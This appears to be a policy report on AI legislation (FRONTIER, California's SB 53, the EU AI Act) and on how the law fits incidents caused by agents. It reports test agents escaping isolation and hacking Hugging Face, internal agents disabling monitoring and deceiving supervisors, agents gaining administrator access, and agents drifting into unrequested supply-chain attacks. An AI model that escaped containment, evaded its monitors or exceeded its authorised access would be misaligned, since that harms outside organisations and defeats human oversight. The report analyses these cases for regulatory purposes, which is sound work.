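Congress could still override, or preempt, whatever California passes. As introduced, FRONTIER would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Emergency suspensions are not among the barred areas, and the rule that makes FRONTIER the only way to halt a model applies only to the federal government. California could therefore probably keep a shutdown power but lose the audits and incident reports it would use to decide when to shut a model down.

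The AEGIS draft goes further by blocking state suspensions too. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that Anthropic had opposed preemption in its June policy framework unless a federal law matched the framework's strongest measures. He thought the draft didn't match them. Cimino answered that common federal standards made sense for public disclosure and incident reports, and that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill without limits on regulation. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut a model down.

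Industry groups want one set of national AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's economist assumed. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while frontier safety laws affect only a few companies. Opponents of preemption value state laws partly because Congress has passed so little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called FRONTIER's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

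On 19 November Trahan's office published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. A state law might require incident reports within 48 hours but only after an injury, while the federal law allowed more time but also covered harmless escapes, so neither would be plainly more protective. A clause that compared the laws duty by duty would cause fewer disputes than one that compared them as a whole.

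According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has drafted another bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers.

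## Agent behaviour that falls outside the rules

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got online and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that no person told them to. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

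Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The California Attorney General's Office filed a lawsuit in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of trouble, and that agents had been leaving the test environment and misusing other organisations' resources for weeks.

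Few of the legal triggers fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents broke into the company's systems but nobody died or was injured. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

| Trigger | Did the attack meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk use, EU AI Act | No | Annex III does not list hacking tests, and the duties start in December 2027 |
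| Critical safety incident, California | No, according to the state's emergency office | Nobody was hurt, though the deception category leaves some room for argument |
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | Unclear | A breach of data protection duties could count, but the Act may not cover a model under test |
| Catastrophic risk, California | The attack itself, no; the risk of a larger one, possibly | The harm was far below the threshold, but the definition covers future harm |
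| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | The closest fit | The definition has no minimum harm, and the Code of Practice names both cyber attack and loss of control |

SB 53's list of events includes unsupervised cyberattacks, so the row on catastrophic risk depends on whether a larger attack, costing more than $1 billion, was a foreseeable and material risk. The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". If it proves that in court, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a worse one. Even then, SB 53 would only have required OpenAI to plan for the risk and send officials a summary of its assessment.

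The European Commission has an easier case over a model on the market than over an unreleased one, and one of the two models was already public. OpenAI could reply that the agents ran on experimental versions, which it does not sell. According to the state, the company leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. That supports OpenAI's point that the versions differ, but it also suggests that the versions under test were more dangerous than the ones it sells.

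### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. The complaint also covers attacks on databases of software code, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The state alleges that in another incident, groups of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

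OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has since spoken of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

The caption of the complaint cites two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Civil Code section 3494 lets authorised officials act to stop a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

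The Attorney General enforces SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention the act, and news reports describe only the two claims. The act could still enter the case indirectly, because the state can use a breach of another law as proof of an unlawful practice under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, though the internal policies and the published framework may be different documents.

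In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

The older laws also offer the state stronger remedies. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

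The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If the court instead counted each Californian reached by a misleading safety claim, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*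 reports that the company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the state's investigation. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in the autumn. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state describing the reply as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. On 22 November Bonta defended the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had ruled on the claims by then.

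### Harm during internal testing

The rule that comes closest to covering harm during testing is California's requirement that large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That summary is not a list of incidents, and most incidents become reportable only when somebody is hurt.

The more than 80 losses of control show how much this leaves out. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed any of these cases. But Bonta's office got the number from the company during its investigation and still complains that it lacks details, which suggests that the reporting system had not fully informed the state.

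Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring reports even when no harm occurs, for example whenever a test agent enters a computer system its developer has no permission to use. Engineers can usually establish from logs whether that kind of access occurred, but they can argue for months about whether a risk was material. The FRONTIER bill and GovAI's recommendations would also cover incidents that harm nobody.

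A broad definition would produce many trivial reports, for example about agents that kept running briefly after a stop command. A rule based on entering somebody else's system would avoid most of these, but it would miss attacks like the one on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which would need a separate rule.

### Many small harms

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a single incident, so ten separate $200 million break-ins at electricity companies might never meet its definition. Smaller harms fall even further short. If agents used the servers of 20,000 organisations without permission over a year of testing, at an average cost of $300 each, the total would be $6 million. Few of the victims would notice, and hardly any would pay a lawyer to recover $300.

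The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many small harms, because harm to property must be serious to count. Even where small harms count as breaches of fundamental rights, each report covers a single error and doesn't give authorities the total harm.

The Unfair Competition Law deals with small harms better than either of these laws. The state can sue on behalf of everyone, and penalties apply per violation, so 20,000 violations at $2,500 would come to $50 million, more than eight times the damage. But the state first has to learn about the violations. Lawmakers could require large developers to report yearly totals for each model, such as the number of outside systems its agents entered without permission and the estimated cost. They could also restore the words "scheme, or course of conduct" to SB 53, so that repeated harm with a common cause would count together.

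### Drift beyond the assigned task

An agent drifts when it takes on work or targets that nobody gave it. The AI Act's nearest provision is Article 25, on customers who change a system's purpose, and it assumes that a person or company makes the change. If a manager only asks a scheduling agent to fill ten interview slots and it ranks the applicants on its own, it is not clear that any person or company has changed its purpose. An authority could argue that the employer adopted the new purpose by using the results. That argument is weaker if the employer didn't know how the agent had chosen whom to interview.

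In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated cyber tasks. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task without being asked to. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

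OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for hacking, were switched off in these runs, and every target was simulated. The result is therefore little evidence of how the version that customers use would behave. It is more relevant to testing inside a laboratory, where developers also work without safeguards. It compares only two models on one kind of task, so it can't show that every new model drifts more than the last.

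*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary office work. It used 157 sequences of requests from a simulated employee, each four to twenty turns long, and the agent's changes to a set of files carried over from one request to the next. The first requests were harmless, but in most sequences a later one, if carried out, would leave a file in an unsafe state, for example by weakening an approval rule. An agent failed only if it actually made the change, whether or not it expressed concern first.

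Nine models together failed in 44.4% of the 1,403 cases the researchers judged. The best model failed 20.5% of the time and the worst 92.9%. On harmless control sequences in the same sensitive settings, the models refused only five times in 1,020, so the better results did not come from models that refused everything.

The simulated employee asked for each unsafe change, so these failures are closer to misplaced obedience than to an agent choosing its own goals. The sequences were also designed to make the models fail, so the rate in real offices would probably be much lower. Who made the request matters for regulation because the AI Act relies on people to oversee an agent. Here the person giving the instructions was leading the agent towards the mistake, so oversight by that person would not have helped.

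Rules could require organisations that deploy agents to decide beforehand which systems each agent may access and which actions it may take, enforce those limits in ordinary software, and record every attempt to exceed them. Singapore's framework already recommends most of this, but following it is voluntary. A binding version would burden a small business with one booking assistant, so lawmakers could start with agents that spend money or change records belonging to other people. Bisconti and colleagues ran some of the models in other companies' agent software, and in some cases the failure rates changed. One combination failed far less often but also did less of the legitimate work, so a strict limit can make an agent safer partly by making it less useful.

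### Deceiving supervisors without injury

The closest rule is SB 53's deception category. It doesn't require an injury, but the company first decides whether the deception raises catastrophic risk enough that it must be reported.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A month later, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both in the lawsuit and alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

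OpenAI disclosed these events itself, which counts in its favour. Whether SB 53 also required it to report them to the state depends on how much the events raised that risk, and nobody outside the company can yet judge that.

CyberScoop reports that METR has told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If an agent deceives an AI monitor, people may not notice. The deception should still meet the part of SB 53's definition that covers undermining a developer's monitoring, but only if someone later discovers it.

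The simplest change would be to remove the catastrophic-risk condition and require a report whenever an agent disables, alters or evades monitoring during real work. Developers could then no longer decide an event was too minor to report. Officials would receive many reports about badly designed alerts, so the law could let developers report most cases in a quarterly list and keep the short deadline for cases where the agent also entered an outside system or gained administrator-level access.

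### Coordination among agents

None of the triggers depends on how many agents act together. The AI Act applies to a system or a model, and SB 53 to a developer and its models. The closest rules are in the EU, where providers of high-risk systems must analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and the Code of Practice lists the ability to collude among the things a provider should consider. Neither rule would necessarily have required OpenAI to test what 1,200 agents might do if they found a way to communicate. Trading agents that all sell at once pose a related problem even if they don't communicate, because each firm can stay within its own limits.

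Darapaneni and colleagues give the AI Act, India's data protection law, China's rules and American federal and state law zero out of three for how they deal with the part of an agent that plans and delegates. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, gets one because it mentions agents. For how they deal with the actions agents take, the AI Act, the NIST framework, China's rules and American law each get one, and India's law gets zero.

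The scoring is harsh in places. The United States scores zero for agents, with a reference to section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted. That section lets two electronic agents form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. This settles an important question about agents, though it doesn't limit what they may do.

The explanation of the EU's score is more useful than the number. If an agent connects systems from several companies, each system may have a provider, but the whole chain has none. No assessment covers the combination, and no article deals with one system handing authority to another. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this by treating linked parts as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. They help less when the parts come from unrelated companies and a deployer's agent chose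 them while working.

Such a chain needs a responsible organisation, and the natural choice is the one that started the task, because it benefits from the result and can refuse to connect to agents it can't identify. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend recording every handoff between agents, including where each instruction came from, so that investigators can trace a harmful action to its source. They expect the EU to deal with agents through a guideline or a revision of the Act rather than a new regulation.

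Responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face was clear because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. A record of 70,000 messages existed, but nobody was reading it in time. A duty to test and monitor agents as a group, with an alert when supposedly separate agents start exchanging messages, would address that failure.

### Agents on models below the size limits

The European Commission can designate models below its computing threshold, but the states' frontier laws give regulators no similar power. A company that uses a small open model to run an agent with access to customers' accounts is therefore outside the frontier laws, and it has heavy duties under the AI Act only if the agent's purpose is high-risk. The University of Toronto's computer worm shows that small open models can also support dangerous agents.

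The results from *Boiling the Frog* suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to how safely it works as an agent. Of the nine models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, failing more than four times as often, yet both are among their makers' smaller and cheaper models. A legal threshold based on size would not have helped a legislator decide which of the two to trust with an office's access records.

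The thresholds suit their original aim. Only the most capable models are likely to find unknown flaws in well-defended networks or help design a weapon, and a size limit exempts small companies from rules written for those dangers. A second set of duties could depend on what an agent can affect. American brokers, similarly, must check every order before it reaches an exchange, however simple the program that generated it. An agent that can move other people's money, change their records or run code on their computers would need enforced limits, logs and a way to report accidents, whichever model it used. The deployer would have most of these duties because it grants the access.

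Such rules would cover far more companies than SB 53 does, including many that have no safety staff. Lawmakers could reduce the cost by letting companies rely on agent software certified to include the limits, as shops rely on certified card readers. Nobody yet certifies agents this way across the economy.

### Can general law fill the gaps?

Unlike the AI statutes, general law applies to testing as well as sale, to models of any size, and to harm well below $1 billion. Bonta sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which the state's AI safety law had not required anyone to report. In his nuisance claim, he also asks the court to prevent more attacks. If the claim succeeds, a judge could impose safeguards that the legislature never enacted.

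The nuisance claim has some support in earlier cases. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a public nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, on evidence that they knew of the danger. What the defendant knew will probably be central again, which may be why the state stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly". But lead paint was in thousands of houses, while most of the harm the state fears from agents has not happened. OpenAI can argue that a risk to "any computer or network connected to the internet" is too general to be a nuisance.

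The deception claim has a different weakness because it depends on what OpenAI told the public. A company that had promised strict control and constant oversight is more exposed to it than one that had promised nothing. If courts punish only broken promises, developers will make vaguer ones. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, but it lets them choose most of the content.

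In the incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The incident may help Attorney General Rob Bonta show a pattern, but his lawsuit would do little for any Australians whose data the agents saw. NPR describes the money he seeks as damages, but the complaint's caption refers to civil penalties, which punish the defendant and don't compensate victims. Restoring money or property would help only people from whom OpenAI had gained it.

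Australian law would not give those people an easy remedy either. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, a prosecutor would have no obvious defendant. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy, but only if it was intentional or reckless. A court might consider it reckless to keep testing after earlier escapes, but recklessness would be harder to establish for the first escape.

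Data protection law fits better. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations, including foreign companies that do business in the country, to collect personal information only by lawful and fair means. If the agents copied records that identified patients, the regulator could argue that OpenAI had collected them unfairly, whatever its staff intended. The regulator could not make this argument if the data identified nobody.

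Each of these laws also depends on somebody discovering the incident. Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents, but a health database may look unchanged after an agent has read it, and people who don't know about an intrusion can't complain to a regulator or sue. OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected. That was right, but it left the company to decide which organisations those were, and the state has been trying since the autumn to obtain the full list of incidents.

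A lawsuit binds only its defendants, so an order against OpenAI would not apply to Anthropic or Meta, which have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it. The commission has broad powers against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation unless the company has also broken a specific rule or order. It has no specific rule on how laboratories test their agents.
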